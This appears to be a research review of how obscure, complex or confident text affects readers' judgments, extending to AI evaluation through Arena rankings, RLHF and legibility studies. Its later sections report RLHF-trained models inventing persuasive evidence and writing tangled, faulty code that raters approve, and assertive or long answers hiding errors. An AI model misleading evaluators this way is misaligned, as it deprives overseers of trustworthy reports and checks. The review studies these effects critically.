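| Credibility | 4.72 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Trustworthiness | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

In the first experiment, with 274 people and five pairs of summaries, simpler text made scientists seem more credible and trustworthy but less intelligent. In the second, with 250 people and 20 pairs, the gains in credibility and trustworthiness were smaller and could have been due to chance. The drop in judged intelligence was small, about a sixth of a point, but it appeared in both experiments.

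Markowitz also averaged the three ratings into a single score. The simple summaries scored slightly higher in the first experiment and about the same in the second, so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed the drop in intelligence ratings. Choosing the better of two AI answers also combines different judgments into one.

The drop contradicts Oppenheimer's result for the sociology abstract, where simpler wording made the author seem more intelligent. One likely reason is that Oppenheimer's long words were needless, while many of the difficult words in a *PNAS* summary are technical terms that the scientist needs. Oppenheimer warned that a long word might make a good impression where it is the best word for the purpose. This comparison also isolates the effect of wording less well than his, because GPT-4 rewrote the whole summary and may have left out details that made the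 research sound impressive.

Participants understood the simple summaries better. In the second experiment, they described the research more accurately in their own words after reading the simple summaries, though their advantage on a multiple-choice question could have been due to chance. They also tended to think that AI had written the complex summaries, which were in fact written by humans. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) mentions widespread reports that people find AI text hard to follow, so that guess might be better now than it was in 2024.

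Older studies also found that readers judged a writer's ability and trustworthiness differently. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) reports that Chartprasert found in 1993 that readers thought writers with a bureaucratic style were more knowledgeable than plain writers, but no more trustworthy. In a 2017 study by Thon and Jucks, readers thought authors of online health information had less integrity when they used technical language.

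Ratings of ability and trust can diverge because people draw on different beliefs for each. A reader may judge a writer to be able because they believe it takes a clever person to produce difficult material. Trust depends more on familiarity, and people tend to take things that are easy to process as familiar. Schwarz et al. describe ten experiments in which people found eBay sellers more trustworthy if their usernames were easy to pronounce. The username mattered about as much as the seller's reputation score, although it doesn't affect whether the goods will arrive. A reader may also wonder why an expert chose not to write clearly, and suspect that they have something to hide. That would fit Thon and Jucks's finding about integrity, but it is a guess about their readers' reasoning.

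Not every kind of difficulty makes people seem clever. Newman and Schwarz found that scientists seemed smarter, and their research more important, when recordings of their talks had better sound. Poor sound gave listeners no reason to think the ideas were deep.

An evaluator might call the more obscure of two AI models more capable and still prefer to rely on the clearer one. A study that measures only perceived capability, or only willingness to rely on a model, could find an effect of obscurity that the other measure would not show.

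### Findings that failed to replicate

The best-known failures concern the claim that hard-to-read text makes people think or learn better. Collins describes the experiment that made the idea famous, in which Alter and colleagues gave students short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. When the puzzles were printed in a hard-to-read font, 65% of the students solved all of them, compared with 10% when the font was clear. Later researchers often failed to find such benefits, according to *Can Intrinsic and Extrinsic Metacognitive Cues Shield Against Distraction in Problem Solving?*, which lists several examples.

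The claim that hard-to-read fonts improve memory has also found little support. A meta-analysis by Xie and colleagues, cited in *Recognition of Studied Words in Perceptual Disfluent Sans Forgetica Font*, covered 25 articles with 3,135 participants and found an effect on recall of almost exactly zero. Designers created Sans Forgetica to help people remember what they read, but *A Distributional Response Time Analysis of the Perceptual Disfluency Effect* cites six studies in which it did not. *Demotivated, but still attentive* tried to replicate a finding that hard-to-read fonts reduce mind-wandering, but found that they only made readers less motivated and had no effect on attention or comprehension.

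These failures do not directly cast doubt on Oppenheimer's conclusion, because he measured readers' opinions of a writer, not the readers' own performance. *Disfluent presentations lead to the creation of more false memories* notes that difficulty often changes people's judgments but not their performance.

Some findings about judgments have also been hard to replicate. FORRT's *Effects of Fluency on Psychological Distance and Mental Construal*, a page from a catalogue of replications, records only one attempt to repeat a 2008 experiment by Alter and Oppenheimer on whether difficult text makes things seem further away, and that attempt failed. Song and Schwarz found that people think food additives are more dangerous if their names are hard to pronounce. Bahník and Vranka replicated this with the original names but not with new ones, which suggests that the result depended partly on the choice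 of names. Oppenheimer's sociology experiment used a single abstract, so its result may also depend on the choice of text.

Schmidt and Heck (2024) ran the closest test of complex wording (abstract in the University of Marburg's *New article on the syntactic complexity of truth judgements*, 2024). They asked people to judge whether trivia statements, written in simple or complicated sentences, were true. People took longer over the complicated ones, but in two large experiments they were just as likely to believe them. In a third experiment, with better-matched statements, people were slightly more likely to believe the simple sentences. Making the complexity more noticeable did not change the result, so there was no sign of the discounting that Oppenheimer inferred from the faint printing.

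The broader theory has some successful replications. Schwarz et al. report that Graf and colleagues repeated nine fluency experiments and found that people's own ratings of ease accounted for the effects. Ease of reading probably does influence what people think of a text and its writer, but less than the early experiments implied, and not always in the same direction.

### Difficult text and text that readers cannot follow

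Oppenheimer thought the results might depend on Stanford students being able to understand the long words and willing to work through them. Even the most complex essays averaged only 4.3 on his seven-point scale of difficulty. A student who works out that "I desire to comprehend" means "I want to understand" can see that the wording was needlessly complex for a simple idea. The long words then look like pretension or poor writing, so it is reasonable to mark the applicant down.

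Readers who cannot work out what a text means cannot tell whether its difficulty was needless, because they have no simple idea to compare the wording with. It becomes plausible that they don't know enough to understand it, an explanation Oppenheimer's students rarely needed. An unfamiliar proof and a page of invented mathematics can leave such readers equally lost. Eriksson's participants were in this position with the equation, and on average they rated the research higher when it was included.

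Total incomprehension may have a different effect from mild difficulty, not just a stronger one. Winkielman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between money and a mug they would have to climb stairs to get. For some people, a little climbing made the mug more attractive and a lot made it less so. Others showed the reverse pattern. Mental effort may differ from physical effort, but Ince expected a similar limit for text and warned businesses not to make their materials impossible to read.

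## Nonsense attributed to a scientist or a guru

Readers who cannot understand a text at all can still judge it by who wrote it. The *authority heuristic* is the habit of judging a claim by its source instead of its content. It is often useful. Most people who accept that E = mc² could not derive the equation, and they are right to take a physicist's word for it.

In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber (2010) argues that readers of a revered author often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp" and admire the author more for being obscure.

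### How obscurity could help a trusted author

Sperber argues that people come to trust an author as an authority because they have found the author's work good or have heard others praise it. They then expect anything by that author to be worth the effort of reading.

*Are we more receptive to bullshit when it comes from a source* (Brogden, 2020), an undergraduate thesis, tests Sperber's idea about how readers respond to a sentence that makes no obvious sense. In Brogden's summary, they can conclude either that the author had no good reason to be so obscure or that the thought was too deep for plain words. Readers who trust the author are unlikely to draw the first conclusion, so they search harder for a meaning that would justify the difficulty.

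The author benefits whether or not readers find a meaning in the text. Readers who find an interesting interpretation credit the author with it, although they may have come up with it themselves, and those who find nothing assume that the idea is beyond them.

Both kinds of reader then share their admiration, which adds to the reputation that leads the next reader to trust the author. Sperber thinks the result can be a "runaway phenomenon of overappreciation". If ten people praise a book but nine of them relied on the first, a newcomer might count ten independent opinions when there is only one.

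This argument applies only to authors readers already trust. It is easy to confuse with the broader claim that obscurity impresses people no matter who wrote the text, and with the milder claim that people give respected authors the benefit of the doubt. The table uses invented ratings out of 7 to show how their predictions differ.

| Explanation | Unknown author, clear text | Unknown author, obscure text | Trusted author, clear text | Trusted author, obscure text |
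|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority adds the same credit to any text | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Authority adds more credit when readers cannot judge the text | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Guru effect | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Obscurity impresses by itself | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

In both the second and third rows, a trusted name helps an obscure text more than a clear one. But only the guru effect requires the author to be trusted before obscurity raises the rating. A proper test therefore has to compare obscure and clear texts by the same trusted author, and then by the same unknown author. Oppenheimer's experiment with two translations of Descartes had this design, and students thought Descartes less intelligent when they read the harder translation. But they could follow both versions, so they had no need to search for a hidden meaning.

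### The same nonsense in 24 countries

*The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiment on nonsense and authority, which analysed ratings from 10,195 people in 24 countries, including Morocco, India, Chile and Denmark.

The researchers produced two passages with the New Age Bullshit Generator, a website that strings spiritual buzzwords together into grammatical sentences. Each passage had three sentences and 37 or 38 words. Every participant read both, one credited to a scientist and the other to a spiritual guru, and the researchers varied which passage went with which source. They introduced the scientist as an authority on particle physics and showed him in an old-fashioned suit against a blackboard of equations. The guru was introduced as an authority on world religions and appeared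 in robes against a purple galaxy. Participants rated the credibility and importance of each passage from 1 to 7.

On average, people rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible than the guru's (95% interval 0.60 to 0.79) and 0.53 points more important. Hoogeveen and colleagues had predicted no overall difference. People who see both sources might guess the study's purpose and answer accordingly, so the researchers also looked only at the first passage each person read. The gap was slightly larger, at 0.83 points.

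The researchers had predicted that people with little religious belief would favour the scientist and that very religious people would favour the guru, but the scientist was rated higher at every level of religiosity. Religious people rated the guru's passage higher than others did, but they also rated the scientist's slightly higher. The gap between the two sources shrank by 0.21 points for each standard deviation of religiosity, so it would be about 0.91 for someone one standard deviation less religious than average and 0.49 for someone one standard deviation more religious.

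The scientist also scored higher than the guru in every country. The gap varied between countries with a standard deviation of 0.16 points, so in most of them it was probably between about 0.5 and 0.9. It was smallest in Japan, China and India, perhaps because the guru looked more familiar there, though Hoogeveen and colleagues call this explanation speculative. They recruited paid online panels in some countries and students in others, which makes comparisons between countries unreliable. Individuals within a country differed from one another much more than countries did.

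The ratings seem to reflect trust that people have outside the experiment. Hoogeveen and colleagues also analysed a survey of 117,191 people in 143 countries. In all but three countries, people trusted scientists more than traditional healers.

It is less clear that participants believed the nonsense. About 76% of them rated the scientist's passage at or above the midpoint of the credibility scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. But the midpoint was also the median rating, and many people may have chosen it because they couldn't tell. They also had nothing to gain from being right. Hoogeveen and colleagues add that when people cannot evaluate a claim, they can rationally either suspend judgment or rely on their existing opinion of the source.

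The experiment shows that a source's authority affects how people rate nonsense. It does not show whether people rate nonsense higher than a clear statement by the same scientist, because every passage was meaningless. Every passage was also attributed to someone, so the gap between the scientist's and the guru's ratings could mean that the scientist's name raised ratings, that the guru's lowered them, or both.

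The study provides only slight evidence that people search harder for meaning when they trust the source. Participants spent a median of 28.3 seconds on the scientist's passage and 27.0 on the guru's, and they were no better at recognising words from the scientist's passage afterwards.

### Nonsense that people think they understand

Van der Miesen, van der Lande and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with recordings in a smaller experiment, *The effect of source credibility on the evaluation of statements*. They wrote 24 statements about the cosmos in pseudo-scientific jargon, had computer voices read them out, and told 176 participants that the words came from a scientist or a guru. Participants rated how true each statement was from 1 to 6. Statements attributed to the scientist averaged 4.16, and those attributed to the guru averaged 3.78. The gap was wider among people with a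 stronger belief in science. *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, which covers three studies with 1,948 people, similarly links belief in science to higher ratings for scientific-sounding nonsense.

In their experiment, van der Miesen and colleagues also asked participants how well they had understood each source, from 1 to 5, a question that most research on nonsense leaves out. The average was 3.45 for the scientist and 3.38 for the guru, a difference too small to matter. Both figures are above the middle of the scale, so people did not, on the whole, report being lost, even though the statements had no real meaning.

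Participants may have found their own meaning in such a statement and credited the speaker with it, as Sperber would expect, or they may have mistaken the familiarity of its words for understanding. In either case, they would have thought they understood it, so a high rating does not quite show that they admired something they found incomprehensible. Someone who cannot follow an advanced proof knows that they have not understood it, and may react differently.

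### Nonsense with no author

People still show some admiration for nonsense when it has no named author. In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate randomly generated sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). They told participants that the statements came from "relevant websites" and asked them to think about what each might mean.

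In the first of four studies, 279 Canadian students rated ten such sentences 2.6 on average, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students gave average ratings above 3, and 18% gave average ratings below 2. In the other three studies, American online workers gave meaningless or very vague statements average ratings that ranged from 2.3 to 2.8.

Two of the studies also included sentences with a clear meaning. In one, 114 people rated nonsense and some deliberately vague tweets by the alternative-medicine author Deepak Chopra 2.72 on average, compared with 3.05 for maxims such as "A wet person does not fear the rain" and 1.44 for plain facts such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". In the other, 232 people rated nonsense 2.29 on average and maxims 3.13.

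The nonsense scored lower than the maxims both times, which suggests that obscurity isn't impressive by itself. It scored more than a point higher than the plain facts, probably because of its vocabulary. Words like "wholeness" and "infinite" sound deep in almost any order, while the plain facts weren't written to sound deep. The nonsense would probably have scored higher if it had also made sense.

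Even this credit may be partly an effect of the method. Four of the five possible answers meant that a statement was profound to some degree, so anyone who was unsure and picked the middle one rated the nonsense "fairly profound". The statements also had some authority because, as Pennycook and colleagues point out, people may assume that a statement in a psychology study was written to mean something.

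People who did well on problems with tempting wrong answers tended to find the nonsense less profound, with a correlation of −0.33 in the first study. Pennycook and colleagues had expected this because they thought reflective people who found no meaning in a statement would be readier to blame the statement than themselves, unlike Sperber's trusting reader. But reflective people may simply have been stricter raters overall. The gap between a person's ratings for maxims and for nonsense better measures whether they can tell the two apart. Its correlation with reasoning was only 0.23 in the third study and 0.10 in the fourth, and the fourth study's result could easily be chance.

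### What a famous name adds

Other experiments have compared the same nonsense with and without an author. *The effect of source credibility on bullshit receptivity* (Ilić and Damnjanović, 2021) found that people thought nonsense more profound when it was attributed to a credible author, and less profound when the author was not credible. The difference in ratings in the 24-country study could therefore reflect both the scientist raising them and the guru lowering them.

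*Who said it?* (2020) describes two studies that used both nonsense and meaningful quotations. A famous author's name made the nonsense seem more profound but had an inconsistent effect on the meaningful quotations. If this pattern is reliable, it rules out a fixed bonus for authority (the first row of the table). We would expect the pattern if people rely more on the source when they can't judge the content, but it is also compatible with the guru effect. The evidence would favour the guru effect only if people rated an author's nonsense above comparable clear statements by the same author.

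In *Hidden wisdom or pseudo-profound bullshit?*, Kara-Yakoubian (2021) tested the search for meaning more directly. In two experiments, 571 people read statements credited to widely admired speakers, such as the Dalai Lama, or to less admired ones, such as Kim Kardashian. Nonsense prompted people to look for meaning only when the speaker was admired. The speaker made no such difference for mundane statements in the first experiment or motivational ones in the second. People also liked statements credited to admired speakers more and thought them more profound.

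This is the best evidence for the middle step of Sperber's argument, that trust and obscurity together lead people to search for meaning. The search did not depend on how long people spent on a statement, so the tiny difference in reading time in the 24-country study is weaker evidence against Sperber than it first seems. The experiments do not show that people who searched and found nothing admired the speaker for it.

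Brogden found a contrary result among 317 people who knew of Chopra, the psychologist Jordan Peterson or both. They rated real quotations from the two men, chosen because earlier ratings of them had correlated closely with ratings of computer-generated imitations. Naming Chopra made no difference, and naming Peterson lowered the ratings slightly, even among his fans. Fans of either man rated his quotations higher whether or not his name appeared. But everyone had answered questions about both men before reading the quotations, so people who saw no names could have guessed the source. Brogden considers this a design flaw, and it would have hidden much of the effect of a name.

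The sources in all these experiments were human, so none tested whether people think more or less of a text they cannot follow when they believe an advanced AI wrote it. The results for credible and uncredible authors suggest that the answer would depend on what readers already think of AI. Readers might rate a baffling page of algebra higher if it carried the name of a model known for solving famous problems, and lower if it carried the name of a chatbot they had caught inventing references. Arena's voters do not see a model's name until they have voted, so their situation is closer to that in Pennycook and colleagues' studies, where unsigned nonsense was rated lower than clear sentences that also sounded wise.

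### Praise under social pressure

Participants in these studies rated statements without having to defend their opinions to anyone, so we can learn little from their answers about how admiration spreads. The runaway admiration Sperber describes requires people to influence one another, which they can do without being sincere.

*The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) gives the example of people praising an unintelligible scholar. Some may join in because they assume the others have understood the text. Others may privately think it is empty but believe they are the only ones who do. Both kinds of praise should stop once people learn what everyone else really thinks.

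People who only pretend to admire the scholar may have a third motive, the fear of being found out. The easiest way to look sincere is to call the doubters shallow, which gives other doubters a reason to keep quiet and makes the praise harder to challenge. In earlier computer simulations by Centola, Willer and Macy, a very small share of true believers could trigger this behaviour across a whole population.

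Willer and colleagues tested the motive in two experiments, a wine tasting and an evaluation of an academic text. In both, participants who had gone along with the group's opinion under social pressure then publicly criticised the one person who had not. In a third experiment, they found that criticising dissenters makes a person's own support look genuine.

These experiments concern conformity in general and do not show that people conform more when judging obscure texts than clear ones. Obscurity could plausibly increase conformity, since a person who calls a difficult text empty risks looking as though they failed to understand it. Private ratings remove that risk, but a reviewer still faces it when commenting on a model's work in front of colleagues who have already praised the work.

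## Raters with little time and models trained on their approval

The scientists and gurus in those experiments did not adapt their sentences to the ratings, but RLHF repeatedly adjusts a model's output towards whatever scores well. It could therefore amplify even a weak preference for output that people cannot follow. The raters are also often in a hurry.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well raters with little time could spot errors before and after the models were trained. The two models were small and are now long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The findings about the raters are more relevant today, because people still have to judge unfamiliar work in a few minutes.

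### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

In the reading task, a model received a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a question about it, and two possible answers. It had to pick one answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a difficult coding problem. The researchers knew which outputs were right because several people with no time limit had determined the answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 automatic tests each.

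Wen and colleagues first trained both models on examples, then trained them to score well on stand-ins for human approval, since asking people about every output would have cost too much. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments from an earlier study and the other on votes from Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how their raters worked. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

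For the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. Wen and colleagues selected these raters from initial groups of 45 and 20, dropping those who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model in a practice round. They paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell raters which version of the model had produced an output. Raters gave their confidence that each output was correct on a stepped scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

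### More approval without more correct answers

A *false positive* is a wrong output that an evaluator judges correct. The researchers calculated the false positive rate only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitating earlier verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
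| Reading, from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs themselves hardly improved. When the reward came from Arena votes, their accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50%, according to *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's critique of the study.

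An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. The scoring rule explains some of this, because it counted a rater who was unsure about a correct answer as rejecting it. It cannot explain the false positives, where raters said that a wrong output was probably right.

The increase in errors was spread across most raters rather than caused by a few gullible ones. After the model was trained, 71% and 76% of raters made more errors with the two reading rewards, as did 90% of the programming raters. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not putting in less effort.

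Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding the models for being right. The models then gave more correct outputs, and their wrong ones misled raters far less often, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, this reward did not improve the explanations, and raters who found them unconvincing often said they were unsure. A developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the models that had not improved.

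### Persuasive arguments and tangled programs

Before training, the reading model's wrong answers were often recognizable because it argued for one answer and then switched to the other, or cited evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. For a question about funding open-access journals, it made up a passage full of economic statistics, which persuaded a rater to agree with the answer. It also picked real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer.

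These changes are persuasion and invention, which is evidence against an obscurity effect. Raters rejected the nonsensical arguments and approved the coherent ones. The trained model's arguments were easy to follow but hard to check, because raters had only three minutes to search 5,000 tokens for a quotation.

The trained model's faulty programs, by contrast, were harder to follow. They had fewer helper functions (named sections of code that each do one job) and more branches and loops, so a reader had to keep track of more possible paths through the code. In one example, the original model had put part of its solution in a separate function, where raters easily found the mistake. The trained model's program had only nested loops and conditions. Raters resorted to writing their own tests, all of which the program passed. It passed just 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's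 program passed 58.3%.

Unreadable code could therefore win approval by hiding its faults. This is an obscurity effect, because raters judged the program more favourably when they could not follow it. But it can occur without raters admiring the code, and nothing in their behaviour suggests that they took tangled code as a sign of a superior programmer. The distinction affects the remedy, because better tests would expose a hidden fault but would not stop an evaluator from being impressed by an untested program.

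The raters' tastes cannot have taught the model to write tangled code, either, because its reward depended on two automatic tests, which give the same result however badly a program is laid out. The tangled code was a by-product of rewarding results alone. Rewarding solutions that are easy to check, as other researchers have tried in mathematics, might have prevented it.

It is also unclear how much poor readability contributed to the false positives. The trained model had become better at passing simple tests and made fewer of the common errors that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Showing raters tidy and tangled versions of the same faulty program would isolate the effect of readability, but Wen and colleagues did not do this.

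### A dispute over the training

Chandna and colleagues planned to build on the experiment but found problems when they ran its code. The reward models for the reading task never received the story, so they could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The model in training received only the beginning of the story. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, it classified 86% to 89% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question, so a model trained on them could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

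They then reran the training with the reward from Arena votes. Under roughly the original conditions, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. Next, they gave both the model and the reward model the full story, which required a newer model that could take in longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

When Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Supplying the whole story therefore made most of the difference to accuracy. The original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts, but the team did not have the computing budget to find out which.

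The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. The training software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A tight limit may encourage dense code, which might account for some of the poor readability. Chandna and colleagues did not test this, and they would be "somewhat surprised" if such limits explained most of the programming result.

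Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward models to imitate people without time to check a long text. They also say they never told the models to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded them for doing so. On the shortened texts, they say popular training software often truncates its inputs, and companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have this problem.

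The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces these results. The original paper presented its training as standard and did not mention that it had shortened the stories or hidden them from the reward models. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human rater part of the study, so their critique does not overturn what the false positive rates showed about people. Raters who had the full passage and three minutes still approved about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers.

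The two sides also disagree about which real situation the experiment resembles. For a question about a story, a developer can give the reward model the story. No such fix exists when people train a model on proofs or analyses they cannot check, and they are then closer to the reward models that never saw the evidence. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

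### Complex answers and assertive ones

Wen and colleagues could not vary obscurity separately from everything else that training changed. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer by giving models hidden instructions about style. One instruction was to sound cautious and unsure of the topic, another to be authoritative and persuasive, a third to use short words, as if the reader were a child, and a fourth to use "complex language, long words and technical terms". The models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and answers to practical questions, such as how to make sloe gin.

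Separate groups of online workers rated the quality of the answers, marked their errors, and judged how assertive and complex they were. The instructions might have changed how many errors the answers really contained, so the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves. For factual errors, the results were as follows:

| Instruction to the model | Error rate found by workers | Error rate found by careful checking | Workers' rate as a share of the careful rate |
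|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

Workers missed most factual errors in every style except the cautious one, although their instructions were to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. An assertive tone made them much more likely to miss errors. Careful checking found about twice as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but workers reported less than a third as many.

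Complexity had no such effect. Workers reported about the same number of factual errors in simple and complex answers, and the complex ones may have contained slightly fewer (18.6% against 25.0%). That difference is unreliable because the 300 answers were split among five styles, and with about 60 answers in each, it amounts to only about four answers.

Complex language did hide one kind of fault. On careful checking, 15.2% of the complex answers repeated themselves, but workers noticed repetition in only 3.2%. For answers with no style instruction, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. Perhaps long words make it harder to notice that two sentences make the same point. If so, the wording hid a fault without making the answer seem profound, as with the tangled programs.

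Complex answers and assertive answers each received slightly higher quality ratings. Across all the answers, quality correlated with complexity at 0.53 and with assertiveness at 0.68. Workers also tended to think simpler answers were less assertive, so a confident tone may explain part of the correlation between complexity and quality. Hosking and colleagues add that higher quality could instead make answers seem more assertive.

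This is still weak evidence on how people respond to text they cannot follow. The answers dealt with everyday subjects, and most readers can probably follow a recipe with some technical terms. The researchers also did not ask whether the workers had understood the answers. The instruction made the style harder, as Oppenheimer's long words did, and an answer about an advanced subject might have produced a different result.

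A separate analysis in the same paper helps explain why raters' preferences are a poor guide to truth. Other workers rated overall quality by whatever standards they liked. Their scores fell most when a model refused to answer and much less when it got facts wrong. Raters also let their general impression affect specific judgments. They marked an answer as less factual when it belonged to a different question, although being off topic does not make a statement false.

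### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Length can raise confidence much as an assertive tone does. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 Americans AI answers to academic multiple-choice questions or trivia. The participants read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was correct.

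The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. With the models' usual explanations, participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the models had useful information about their likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

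In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' length and how sure they sounded. The shortest ones stated only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Short explanations added a brief reason, and long ones typically ran 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

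The participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers about it.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading superficially and using length as a cue. Some readers may have been unable to follow the long explanations and taken them as a sign of expertise, which would be an obscurity effect. Others may have understood every sentence and been persuaded by the greater number of reasons. The experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it did not measure understanding or compare clear and obscure explanations of equal length.

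Expressions of doubt worked better. When the researchers selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This did not help them answer the multiple-choice questions, though, since knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who doesn't have a better one.

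### How public rankings correct for style

If length and tone affect individual judgments, they will also affect rankings based on millions of votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction for length and formatting. They added a term for style to Arena's Bradley–Terry model. With length as the only feature, the formula is:

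$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z$ is the relative difference in length, and $\gamma$ is how strongly voters favour longer answers. As before, $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. The statistical model estimates the strengths and $\gamma$ together from the votes. In an invented example, model A wins 60% of its votes against model B and always writes twice as much, so $z$ is one third. If the estimate of $\gamma$ from votes across the whole site is 1.2, length adds 0.4 to the sum, which by itself gives A about a 60% chance of winning. The correction would therefore rate the two models as equally strong.

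The full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. Length mattered much more than the other three. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* A rival ranking, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), adjusts for answer length, formatting and loading time.

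Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) gives a more recent example. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from conversations that started with a single model and that the site later turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its formula.

Obscurity is harder to record than any of these features because it depends on the reader as well as the text. A proof that one voter finds clear may mean nothing to another. A readability score is the closest substitute. *Chatbot Arena analysis*, a blog post about 140,000 Arena votes, calculates the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, among other features. That score uses only the length of words and sentences, so a meaningless statement in short words would count as easy to read.

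Arena could instead ask voters whether they had followed each answer. Even then, the correction would work only if the same model was sometimes easier and sometimes harder to follow than its rivals. The length correction relies on the same kind of variation to separate a preference for long answers from a preference for a particular model. If one model were consistently harder to follow than all the others, the formula could not separate the votes it gained through obscurity from those it gained through ability.

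The correction could also go too far. Li and colleagues warn that length and quality may have a common cause, since an answer that works step by step can be both longer and better. Obscurity and ability can be linked in the same way, so removing every advantage associated with obscurity would penalise a model whose answers are hard to follow because it is solving harder problems.

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked models by what happens when people use them as agents, including whether users download the models' files or ask for another attempt. This can reveal faults that a voter would miss, because a user who cannot read a program will still ask for another attempt if it crashes. But a flawed proof or statistical analysis does not crash, and a user who cannot follow it may download it without asking for another attempt.

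## Maths solutions that become harder to check as models are trained

Wen and colleagues' model wrote tangled programs although nothing in its reward favoured tangled code. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI found a similar side effect in school mathematics. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained a model from the GPT-4 family on word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. It got far more answers right, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible.

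For OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers recruited 75 contractors to test whether people could still check the model's work. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Half of the solutions were wrong. After dropping four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments. The paper reports that people took longer and made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a check is most useful.

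Training for correctness alone clearly reduced *legibility*, which is how well a person with limited time can follow and check a model's solution. It is less certain how much of the loss came from confusing content, because longer solutions also take up more of the 45 seconds available for reading.

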